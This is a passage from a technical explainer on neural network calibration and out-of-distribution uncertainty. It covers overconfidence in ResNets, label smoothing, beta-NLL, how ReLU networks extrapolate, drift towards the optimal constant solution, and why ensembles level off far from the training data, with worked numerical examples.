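- Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to make training more stable: a six-layer network was slightly more accurate with it but worse calibrated, whatever the learning rate.
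- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights: ECE fell as they increased the penalty on the 110-layer ResNet, and it kept falling well after accuracy had passed its best point.

The log-loss mechanism fits most of these results. A deeper or wider network can classify nearly all its training examples correctly, and after that only more confidence can lower the loss. Weight decay limits how far the logits can grow. Guo and colleagues found the effect of batch normalisation hard to explain, and said they could not claim causality for any of the four features.

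The most direct evidence in "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" is a training curve. Lowering the learning rate of a 110-layer ResNet after 250 passes through the data immediately reduced both its test error and its test log loss. The log loss then rose for the rest of training, while the error fell further, from 29% to 27%. An engineer who watched only the error would keep training and end up with a more accurate network whose probabilities were worse.

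### Newer networks

Some of the much larger networks that followed were well calibrated, which suggests that size itself does not cause miscalibration. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer were among the best calibrated, and both were also highly accurate. Neither uses convolutions, the small filters that a ResNet applies across the whole image.

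Within most families, size had a small effect on calibration. In one comparison of two ViT models, the larger had a lower error rate (0.118 versus 0.194) but a higher ECE (0.017 versus 0.010). Between families, a ViT was better calibrated than a BiT (a large ResNet) at the same accuracy, and no change in the BiT's size closed the gap.

More pretraining data did not reduce the calibration error either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After they corrected each model's average confidence by temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, the ECE of the smallest model was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. Longer pretraining made the models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

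Minderer and colleagues ruled out size and pretraining as full explanations and suggested that architecture is a major determinant of calibration. They inferred this by elimination, and some of their own results also point to training. SimCLR is a ResNet like BiT, but it learns its features without labels, and it was worse calibrated than BiT at the same accuracy. The size effect is also fragile. Among the BiT models, whether ECE rose or fell with the error rate depended on the number of bins, because the sampling noise in ECE is larger for less accurate models.

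By 2025 the typical error on ImageNet had changed from overconfidence to underconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three established networks with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and found that the newer ones were systematically underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, while a ViT classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the ViT, so most of ConvNeXt's miscalibration was general underconfidence that a single constant could correct.

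Architecture doesn't explain this change well, since ConvNeXt is convolutional while BEiT and EVA are transformers. The ranking of architectures also changed with the data. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the designs to ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retinal images, and the two convolutional networks were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four. They did not isolate the causes, because the networks they downloaded differed in design, pretraining data and training recipe all at once. A developer therefore can't infer a network's calibration from its age, size or type, and has to measure it on data from the intended use.

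### How regularisation produces underconfidence

One known cause of underconfidence is label smoothing, which replaces the training target of 1 for the true class and 0 for the others with softer values. With smoothing α and K classes, the targets are

1 − α + α/K for the true class, α/K for every other class.

With label smoothing at α = 0.1 and ten classes, the target probabilities are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss now has a minimum at a finite margin between the logits, ln(0.91/0.01) = 4.5, so the logits no longer grow without limit. A network that fits these targets will report a confidence of about 0.91 on images like those it trained on. This value comes from the engineer's choice of α, not from the network's accuracy, so the network is still overconfident if it is right on 85% of new images and underconfident if it is right on 97%.

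Minderer and colleagues tested how label smoothing affects calibration by training the same network on ImageNet with different amounts of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing seemed to improve calibration, but the best amount depended on how heavily they had corrupted the test images. After temperature scaling, the network without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. They concluded that smoothing only lowers confidence, as temperature scaling can, but without being fitted to the network's errors. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in their comparison trained with label smoothing, was also the only one that was strongly underconfident.

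Mixup should have a similar effect. It trains the network on blends of two images with blended labels, so a mixture of 70% cat and 30% dog has targets of 0.7 and 0.3. When most training examples are blends, few have a target of 1, and the network may become less confident on unblended images too. *h-calibration* lists mixup, label smoothing, weight decay and early stopping among the remedies for overconfidence, but it also cites negative reports about them and notes that they have no direct theoretical link to calibration error. Very strong weight decay could also cause underconfidence by keeping the logits too small. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, ECE rose only slightly at the strongest setting, and they suspected that the penalty was interfering with training itself.

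Lowering confidence can also make it less informative. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) reports that existing calibration methods can improve calibration metrics while worsening refinement, which is how well the confidences separate right predictions from wrong ones.

### Variance in numerical predictions

A network that predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² can become overconfident in much the same way as a classifier. For a given μ, its loss, ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/2σ², is lowest when the variance matches the squared error on the training data. If the river network fits its training days with errors of only 1 cm, the standard deviation that minimizes the training loss is also 1 cm, even if the errors on new days are 15 cm.

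Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, identified a different problem, in which the network assigns a large variance to examples that it could have learned to predict. It follows from the derivatives of the loss:

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²,

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / 2σ⁴.

The derivative with respect to the variance pushes the variance towards the squared error. The derivative with respect to the mean determines how strongly an example corrects the mean, and its size is the error divided by the variance. Suppose the river network is wrong by 40 cm on days of snowmelt and by 5 cm on ordinary days, and its predicted standard deviations have already adjusted to 40 and 5. A snowmelt day then corrects the mean with strength 40/1600 = 0.025, and an ordinary day with strength 5/25 = 0.2. If the loss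 were half the squared error, the strengths would be 40 and 5. A snowmelt day therefore has eight times the influence of an ordinary day under squared error, but only one eighth the influence under the log loss.

As the fit on ordinary days improves, their predicted variance shrinks and their influence on training grows further, while the snowmelt days keep their poor fit and large variance. Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated this effect on a sine curve of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network that minimised squared error fitted the curve in 100,000 updates. With the log loss, the network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a variance wide enough to cover the wave, and after ten million updates it still had not fitted part of the curve. By then the poorly fitted points had so little weight that it was as if they were being sampled with probability 0.00001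 instead of 0.001.

Giving less weight to outcomes that really are noisy protects the mean from outliers, and other researchers have described this as a useful property of the loss. But during training the network cannot tell noise from a pattern it has not learned yet. In a simulated task with a sliding object, the examples the network neglected were the most important, because they contained the physical interactions the model was supposed to predict.

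The inflated variance may be well calibrated. If the network predicts an error of 40 cm on snowmelt days and is wrong by about 40 cm, ENCE will show no problem. But it is a mistake to interpret all of this variance as aleatoric uncertainty, because much of it comes from a poor fit that better training would remove.

The correction that Seitzer and colleagues propose, β-NLL, multiplies the loss of each example by σ^(2β), and treats this factor as a constant when computing derivatives. The derivative for the mean becomes

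(μ − y) / σ^(2−2β).

At β = 0 this is the ordinary log loss, and at β = 1 the mean learns as it would under squared error. They recommend β = 0.5, which divides the error by the standard deviation. In the river example, both kinds of day would then have a strength of 1. The table gives the root mean squared error on five of their tasks.

| Task | Log loss | β = 0.5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
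| Sliding object | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 |
| Robot arm moving an object | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00103 |
| Energy dataset | 2.25 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Yacht dataset | 1.22 | 2.35 | 0.78 |
| Depth in photographs | 0.385 | 0.379 | 0.378 |

The correction cut the error by 40% or more on three of the tasks but did worse on the yacht data, where results varied widely between repeats. Log-likelihood, which scores the whole predicted distribution and is better when higher, rose from 18.7 to 24.7 on the robot task but fell from −4.5 to −7.5 on depth prediction. Replacing the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed Student's t gave a log-likelihood of 30.4 on the robot task, but a less accurate mean than β-NLL. The correction most clearly helps with poor means. The experiments show less about its effect on calibration, because neither the error nor the log-likelihood measures calibration separately.

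### When a proper scoring rule produces calibration

Minimising the log loss can produce miscalibrated networks even though the log loss, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule guarantees calibration only for the predictor with the lowest expected loss, out of all possible predictors, over the whole data distribution. But training searches only a limited family of predictors and uses a finite sample.

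A limited family of models can prevent calibration even with unlimited data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one input x and two equally common classes. Class 0 is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and class 1 between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest loss has a slope of about 1.45. At x = 0.9 it gives class 1 a probability of 0.79 when the truth is 0.5, and at x = 1.5 it gives 0.90 when the truth is 1. A constant output of 0.5 belongs to the same family and is perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher loss.

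A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its outputs alone can reduce the expected loss. If a model predicts with 0.8 confidence and is right 70% of the time, for example, replacing every 0.8 with 0.7 lowers the loss. Błasiok and colleagues proved an approximate version for gradual adjustments, whose size changes no faster than the output itself. For squared error, the square of the smooth calibration error is at most the reduction in loss that these adjustments can achieve. If they can reduce the loss by no more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

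Logistic regression fails this test because it can't change the shape of its output curve. A deep network needs only a few more layers to represent a gradual adjustment of its output, so Błasiok and colleagues expect training to find any easy gain from such an adjustment. Their argument is heuristic, not a theorem about actual networks.

The condition that most often fails is that no easy gain in the loss remains on new data. Training removes easy gains in the training loss, but in the CIFAR-100 experiment the test loss rose as training continued. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) attributes the difference in calibration between image classifiers and language models to when developers stop training. Developers of classifiers often watch the test error and continue after the test loss has begun to rise, while developers of language models watch the loss itself and stop before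 it rises. All the base language models in that study (models before any fine-tuning) were well calibrated when they answered without first writing out their reasoning.

Błasiok and colleagues similarly attribute the better calibration of newer image classifiers to massive datasets, with which minimising the training loss is nearly the same as minimising the test loss. The BiT results are some evidence against this, since pretraining on 300 million images did not consistently improve calibration over pretraining on 1.3 million. They are not decisive, because every BiT model finished its training on the same ImageNet images and could still overfit them.

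Label smoothing breaks another condition, that the targets must be real outcomes. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, a network that minimised the expected loss perfectly would report 0.82 for a class whose true probability is 0.9, because the loss is still proper but is computed on the smoothed labels.

Even when all these conditions hold, an input outside the support of the training distribution doesn't contribute to the expected loss, so a network can give it any confidence without changing the loss.

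## What a single network predicts outside the support of its training data

Inputs outside the support don't contribute to the training loss, so functions that fit the training data equally well can differ enormously elsewhere. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with the sine function and a ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it. Between −π and π the two never differ by more than 0.007, so if the data is noisy enough, no test in that range can distinguish them. At 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. A network's output outside the support therefore depends on its architecture and the details of its training.

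A classifier can become more or less confident as inputs move away from its training data, depending on the kind of distance. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that the confidence of a common type of classifier approaches 1 as an input moves away from the data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that outputs on unfamiliar inputs usually drift towards a constant, which for a classifier generally means lower confidence.

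### Scaling an input without limit

A ReLU unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. If we multiply an input x by a growing factor α, it moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line never returns to a region it has left, and beyond some point it stays in one region forever. With two classes, the logits in that region are

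f₁(αx) = α(v₁·x) + a₁, f₂(αx) = α(v₂·x) + a₂,

and the margin between them is

m(α) = α(v₁ − v₂)·x + (a₁ − a₂).

The confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|m|)), where m is the margin, so it approaches 1 as the margin grows in either direction. If m = 0.5α + 0.1, the confidence is 0.65 at α = 1, 0.994 at α = 10 and 0.99996 at α = 20. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because dividing the logits by a constant only increases how far the input has to move to reach the same confidence.

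The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU units, and average or max pooling. It assumes that inputs can grow without limit, and it holds for almost every direction. It also requires that no two logits have identical weights within a region. If two did, v₁ − v₂ would be zero and the confidence would stay at a value set by the constants a₁ and a₂. Hein and colleagues find identical weights hard to imagine in a normally trained network unless its output is constant.

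But nearly identical weights are enough to keep the confidence nearly flat over a realistic range of inputs. With a margin of 0.005α + 0.6, the confidence is 0.65 at α = 1 and only 0.67 at α = 20. The theorem guarantees that the confidence eventually approaches 1, but not how large α must be for that to happen.

Hein and colleagues scaled images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for photographed house numbers (SVHN). Most of the scaled images were no longer valid because their pixels exceeded the maximum brightness. When they cut the pixels back to the valid range, the confidence stayed above 95% for more than 98% of the images.

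### Predicted numbers and predicted variances

A network that predicts a number has no softmax to bound its output, so the prediction can grow without limit. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues trained small networks to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3 (*Exactness at Inference*, 2026). Beyond x = 3, a ReLU network roughly follows the curve's tangent at that point, 6x − 9. Its error is therefore about (x − 3)², which is 9 at x = 6 and 81 at x = 12.

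Networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, did the same. Although a single GELU unit flattens out on one side, the outputs of 14 of 15 trained networks kept growing on both sides because the networks contained units that faced both ways. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Rocha and colleagues describe its error as bounded, but that is wrong for this target. The network's output is bounded while x² keeps growing, so the error keeps growing too.

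A network's error can stay small outside the support of its training data. A ReLU network trained on |x| extrapolates almost perfectly because the function consists of two straight lines and its only bend is inside the training range. A sawtooth also consists of straight lines, but a network trained on three of its fifty teeth won't predict the other forty-seven, because their bends are outside the training range.

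Layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, can stop a ReLU network's output from growing indefinitely as its input is scaled up. It subtracts the mean of the values in a layer and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the values doubles their mean and standard deviation, so the result stays the same. Once an input is large, scaling it up further therefore has almost no effect on the layers that follow. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its expected output bounded, whatever the training data. Without such a layer, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs.

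They then trained ordinary networks with two layers of 128 units on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Networks without layer normalisation continued the local trend past the edge of the data, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off. The position of the normalising layer made little difference. The guarantee depends on training by gradient descent, because other weights that fit the data equally well can produce arbitrarily large outputs.

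Ziomek and colleagues present this as a safety property, and it is one for a robot arm that must not receive an extreme voltage, but it does not make the predictions accurate. On the parabola, a prediction that levels off has an even larger error far from the data than one that grows linearly. By the same reasoning, the confidence of a classifier with layer normalisation may level off at any value, low or high, as its input is scaled up.

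A predicted variance outside the support is just another network output. If a ReLU network outputs ln σ², that output also eventually becomes a straight line in α, so the predicted variance grows exponentially, shrinks exponentially toward zero or, when the slope is close to zero, stays roughly constant. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg, 2022) reports an experiment on synthetic data in which the predicted variance levelled off at an arbitrary constant. The model computes the variance as a ratio of network outputs. If both outputs grow linearly with distance, their ratio approaches a constant, which may explain the result.

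A constant variance is especially misleading when the error in the mean keeps growing. If the ReLU network for x² predicted a standard deviation of 2 everywhere outside the data, its error would be 4.5 standard deviations at x = 6 and about 40 at x = 12. A threshold on the standard deviation would accept both predictions or reject both.

### Drift towards the optimal constant solution

Kang and colleagues studied inputs with many dimensions, mostly images. They compared network outputs with the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

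c* = the c that minimises (1/N) Σ L(c, y_i).

For a classifier trained with the log loss (also called cross-entropy), c* is the list of class frequencies in the training data. With squared error, it is the average training label. For a network that predicts a mean and a variance, it is the mean and variance of all the training labels.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs from a different source or with added corruption. The datasets included small photographs, ImageNet, pictures of household objects, skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. They used convolutional networks for images and DistilBERT, a transformer, for text. They trained with log loss for classification, the log loss of a normal distribution for numerical predictions, and squared error for networks that predict the reward of each possible decision.

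The OOD score measures how unfamiliar a test set is. It is the average probability that a simple classifier, trained to distinguish test inputs from training inputs, correctly gives to the test set. The score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the optimal constant solution, fairly consistently across datasets, losses and architectures.

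In the networks that predicted a variance, the predicted variance grew as the inputs became less familiar, as it should if the outputs are approaching the variance of all the labels. This is evidence against the explanation that outputs simply shrink on unfamiliar inputs, which could also account for low confidence in classifiers because small logits mean low confidence.

The OOD score is a rough measure of distance from the support. It can't exceed 1, so once inputs are far enough away to be detected perfectly, moving them further out doesn't change the score. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, the score can also be high for inputs inside the support. If a test set contains only one type of training image, the classifier can easily recognise those images even though the network handles them well.

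In the Amazon experiment, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, to strengthen the shift. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the outputs closer to the constant.

### Shrinking features and constant biases

A layer multiplies the features φ(x) from the previous layer by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, which doesn't depend on the input. If Wφ(x) is small, b determines most of the result. Kang and colleagues propose that this happens with unfamiliar inputs, and they tested the idea on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

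They first measured the size of Wφ(x) as they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs. In the later layers, it fell steadily as the changes grew, and the fall became larger from layer to layer. They then compared the features with the directions that W amplifies most. Features of familiar images lay mostly along these directions and features of altered images less so, which would explain why Wφ(x) was smaller for the altered images. Finally, they set the features near the end of the network to zero, so that only the biases contributed to the output, and the output was close to the optimal constant solution.

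The same drift appeared in a larger network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and other artistic renditions. It also appeared in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither, so normalisation isn't necessary for it.

Their theory covers a simpler case, a deep two-class ReLU network with a bias only in the last layer. Training pushes the network's weight matrices towards rank one, so each matrix responds almost only to a single direction in its input. If the features at any layer have only a small component along that layer's direction, the final output is small. The measurements support the hypothesis that unfamiliar inputs produce such features, but it has not been proved.

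The bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It matches the class frequencies only if these examples have the same class mix as the whole dataset. If 90% of the data belong to one class but the examples near the boundary are split evenly, the bias is zero and the output moves towards 50/50 instead of 90/10.

In two of the tests, the outputs did not drift toward the constant. In one, an adversarial attack made small changes to images of digits to fool the classifier. The altered digits produced larger features than the originals, and their outputs were further from the constant. The attack may have aligned the features more closely with the weights.

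The other exception was a network that predicts age from photographs of faces. Its outputs moved towards the constant when Kang and colleagues blurred the photographs, but away from it when they added impulse noise, which alters scattered pixels. With the noise, the features grew and the predicted ages rose. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the drift depends on whether an unfamiliar input contains the patterns that the network uses, which is hard to know in advance.

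### When the constant looks moderate

The training labels determine whether an input would trigger an alarm when the network predicts the optimal constant solution for it. The figures below are calculated from the definition of that solution, not measured.

With ten equally common classes, the constant prediction gives each class a probability of 0.1, which is the greatest possible uncertainty. With two classes that make up 90% and 10% of the data, it gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so its confidence is 0.90 and its entropy is 0.325 nats, out of a maximum of 0.693. Many familiar inputs would have a confidence of 0.90 or less, so a confidence threshold based on them would probably miss an input that receives the constant prediction.

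For numerical predictions, the constant's variance is the average noise variance plus the variance of the true means, by the law of total variance. Suppose the data contain two equally large groups with the same mean and noise standard deviations of 2 and 20. The constant's standard deviation is then √((4 + 400)/2), or about 14.2, which is less than the 20 the network should predict for half of its familiar inputs. If the group means were 0 and 100 instead, the standard deviation would be about 52, and any sensible threshold would flag it. The constant's uncertainty therefore tends to look moderate when the noise varies a lot between inputs but the means don't.

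In the river example, the alarm threshold was a standard deviation of 60 cm. If river levels in the training data had an overall standard deviation of 50 cm, a network that reverted fully during the record storm would predict the average level with a standard deviation of 50 cm, which is too low to trigger the alarm. If the river then rose three metres above average, the error would be six standard deviations.

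A classifier that has fully reverted to the constant gives every unfamiliar input the same prediction, like the rain model that always predicts "no rain". Its predictions are calibrated if the unfamiliar inputs have the same class mix as the training data, and overconfident if the common class is rarer among them.

Moderate uncertainty can also occur with balanced classes, because the drift can be partial. The table shows how confidence changes as features shrink but keep their direction. In the balanced case, the top class for a familiar image has a margin of 8 over each of the nine others. In the 90/10 case, the biases favour the common class by ln 9, or about 2.2, and the features of a familiar image from the rare class favour the rare class by 6.2.

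| Size of features, relative to a familiar image | Ten balanced classes | Two classes, 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.997 | 0.98, rare class |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.71, rare class |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.66, common class |
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.90, common class |

In the 90/10 case, confidence falls and then rises as the features shrink, so the network is more confident on inputs with the smallest features than on inputs with somewhat larger ones. Uncertainty therefore doesn't always increase with distance from the training data, even when the drift works as Kang and colleagues describe.

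Rocha and colleagues consider reversion more dangerous than divergence in one respect, because people are less likely to question a plausible mid-range prediction than an obviously extreme one. This is a judgement, not an experimental result, but it fits these examples. A simple range check would eventually catch the ReLU network's predictions for x², but it would not catch a river forecast of the average level.

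### Making the constant a cautious decision

Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the loss so that the constant corresponds to a cautious decision. They tested this on selective classification, in which the system may abstain instead of naming a class. The reward was +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the reward of each option, and the system chose the option with the highest predicted reward.

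With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. The optimal constant solution is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and a network that reverts to it will abstain. As CIFAR-10 images became noisier, the reward-predicting system abstained more often. An ordinary classifier with an option to abstain almost never did, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting system's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. It also came fairly close to an oracle, a classifier that Kang and colleagues had calibrated on the unfamiliar images.

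The comparison omits the obvious alternative of an ordinary classifier that abstains below a confidence threshold chosen on familiar data. Naming a class with probability p of being right gives an average reward of p − 4(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.8. If this classifier's confidence drifted towards 0.1, it would abstain too. So the experiment shows that the constant can be used, but not that predicting rewards is better than thresholding confidence.

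The method also depends on the class frequencies. If the classes are split 90/10, always naming the common class scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = +0.5 on average, more than abstaining. A network that reverted to that constant answer on unfamiliar inputs would name the common class every time.

### Two kinds of distance

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, point out that Hein and colleagues use "far from the training data" for an input multiplied by a large number, while they themselves use it for unfamiliar images whose pixels stay in the normal range. If z is the vector of final features and the biases are small, the logit for class i is

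w_i·z = ‖w_i‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_i,

where θ_i is the angle between the features and the weights for that class. In a ReLU network, multiplying the input by a large enough factor makes the features longer, so the differences between the logits grow and the confidence approaches 1. An unfamiliar image with normal pixel values matches fewer of the patterns that the network learned to detect. Its features tend to be shorter and to align less well with the weights of any class, and both usually lower the confidence. The two results describe the same formula as ‖z‖ grows and as it shrinks.

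Two-dimensional illustrations are a poor guide to how image classifiers behave on unfamiliar inputs. When an input is two numbers and both matter for the class, moving away from the data usually makes a relevant number larger. An image can be unfamiliar in thousands of ways unrelated to the features that separate the classes, and a deep network filters most of them out. Pearce and colleagues report that softmax confidence distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 75% to 99% across datasets and architectures, where 50% is chance.

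Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results differently. They argue that only networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no normalisation diverge, partly because softmax probabilities can't. But Hein and colleagues proved their theorem for softmax classifiers, whose logits diverge and drive the probability of one class to 1, so a bounded output can settle at an extreme as well as in the middle.

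Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, argue that unfamiliar images do not always produce smaller feature norms, and that earlier observations of this pattern came mostly from simple networks with very long training. In SwinV2-B, a modern ImageNet transformer, the norms varied widely even among training images, both between and within classes. Very plain images, such as a single colour, often had small feature norms because they activate little in the network.

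This weakens the case for the simplest version of the mechanism, in which unfamiliar inputs have short features, but not necessarily the case for the drift. Kang and colleagues measured features after multiplication by the weights, and even long features contribute little to the output if they lie mostly outside the weights' main directions.

Hein and colleagues' tests on natural images are consistent with partial drift. They ran each network on images from datasets it was not trained on, and set a confidence threshold that 95% of test images from the dataset it was trained on passed.

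| Trained on | Mean confidence, familiar images | Mean confidence, unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar images that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.49–0.82 | 0.3–37% |
| SVHN | 0.98 | 0.72–0.73 | 32–35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.74–0.80 | 67–78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.53–0.59 | 82–89% |

Confidence fell in every case but stayed far above the 0.1 or 0.01 that full reversion would give with balanced classes. For the two CIFAR networks, most of the unfamiliar images were only moderately uncertain, meaning that they fell on the familiar side of the threshold. The CIFAR-10 network has no class for house numbers, so it misclassified every SVHN image, yet 78% of those images fell on the familiar side.

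Confidence also did not reliably fall further for stranger inputs. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.83 on blurred random noise, higher than on any of the natural collections. When Hein and colleagues adjusted the noise to maximise confidence, the mean reached 1.000 for all four networks. This resembles the adversarial exception that Kang and colleagues found.

Pearce and colleagues attributed the failures of softmax confidence more to overlap than to extrapolation. Overlap occurs when an unfamiliar image produces nearly the same final-layer features as a familiar one, so the network gives both about the same confidence. No score computed from those features alone can separate the two images. Networks with broader pretraining had less overlap.

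### Differences between networks

Two networks trained the same way can also disagree outside the support of their data. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained 100 small ReLU networks, differing only in their random seeds, on two examples, input 0 with label 0 and input 1 with label 1. All the networks predicted well at these points, but their probabilities in between varied. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs made the networks' predictions between the two points much more similar.

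The gap lies between training points, so it is inside the convex hull of the data but outside the support. A user with only one of these networks would see a single curve across the gap, and a probability of 0.65 at x = 0.5 would reflect the random seed, not evidence about the label. Training several networks reveals the disagreement in this example, but networks whose outputs all approach the same constant would make similar predictions even far from the training data.

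## Why ensembles and approximate Bayesian methods level off outside the support

An ensemble can flag an unfamiliar input only if its members disagree about it, and they may agree closely while all being wrong. For a numerical prediction, we can write the output of member k as

f_k(x) = y(x) + b(x) + e_k(x),

where y is the true value, b is the average error of the networks that this training procedure could produce, and e_k is the member's own deviation from that average. The ensemble's spread estimates the typical size of e_k. Adding members averages e_k out of the prediction but leaves b unchanged, and because b is the same for every member, it doesn't affect the spread.

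The members of a deep ensemble share their training data, architecture and training procedure, all of which can contribute to b. Suppose a river rises much faster once the ground is saturated, but no day in the records was wet enough to saturate it. Every network trained on those records will miss the faster rise. Training each member on its own random resample won't help, because no resample contains such a day. The data keep both b and e_k small inside the support, but the two need not grow at the same rate outside it.

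The spread can even grow without limit and still fall behind the error. For the ReLU networks trained on x², the error at a distance d past the edge of the data is about d². If the members' slopes vary with a standard deviation of 2, their spread is 2d, and the error in standard deviations is

z = d² / 2d = d/2.

So z is 1 at d = 2, where the uncertainty looks right, and 5 at d = 10. If we set an uncertainty threshold of 25 based on familiar inputs, the ensemble flags nothing until d = 12.5, where the error is already 156.

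### Classifiers that are all certain

The spread of a classifier's probabilities can't grow without limit, because they stay between 0 and 1. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved that the uncertainty of an ensemble of ReLU classifiers converges to a fixed value as one feature of the input is multiplied by a growing factor α and the others are held constant. An example is a patient record with an ordinary age and weight but an impossible blood pressure. The argument begins like Hein and colleagues' argument for single networks. Beyond some α, each member stays in one affine region, and if every logit there has a non-zero slope, the softmax saturates and the member's probabilities level off. The uncertainty score is computed from a fixed number of members, so it levels off too.

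Ulmer and Cinà carried out the last step for four scores: the highest class probability, the variance of the class probabilities across members, the entropy of the averaged prediction, and mutual information. The argument applies to any method that combines several ReLU networks, including Monte Carlo dropout and variational methods, which draw the weights from an approximate posterior.

The theorem doesn't specify the fixed value, but we can work it out in the usual case. If the slopes in a member's final region all differ, the member ends up giving one class a probability of 1. The ensemble's score then depends only on how many members favour each class. With two classes and five members that split 4 to 1, the averaged probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is

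−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50 nats,

or 72% of the maximum, however far away the input lies. A 3-to-2 split gives 0.67 nats and full agreement gives zero. These are the only possible values for five saturated members.

A familiar but ambiguous input, for which every member predicts 80/20, also has an entropy of 0.50 nats. If such inputs are common, a threshold on total entropy will accept the distant input. Mutual information would distinguish the two, but when all five members are certain of the same class, both mutual information and total entropy are zero.

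The condition on the slopes can fail near a decision boundary. If the input moves parallel to the boundary, it stays the same distance from it, and small sideways steps continue to change the prediction. For one network trained on two classes of points in the plane, about 6.3% of the plotted points lay in a region with a zero slope. Two logits with equal nonzero slopes have the same effect, and the stated condition doesn't exclude this case. In both cases the uncertainty still settles at a fixed value along the path, so it doesn't keep growing with distance.

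Ulmer and Cinà plotted the uncertainty of several methods on the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points. A single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large open-ended regions of constant uncertainty. These regions were less apparent in an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages the members to differ. Ulmer and Cinà accept that sufficiently diverse members could detect distant inputs, but say this often fails in practice.

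Their theorem, like that of Hein and colleagues, describes a limit that realistic inputs may never approach. It also doesn't apply to categorical inputs, which can't be made arbitrarily large.

### A distribution over the weights

A Bayesian method averages over a whole distribution of weights rather than a few ensemble members. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved that when a two-class network has a normal distribution over its weights, its confidence far from the data has an upper bound below 1. A distribution over the last layer's weights alone is enough for this.

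Let φ(x) be the features that enter the last layer, and let the last layer's weights have mean μ and covariance Σ. The logit is then also normally distributed, with

mean m = μ·φ and variance s² = φᵀΣφ.

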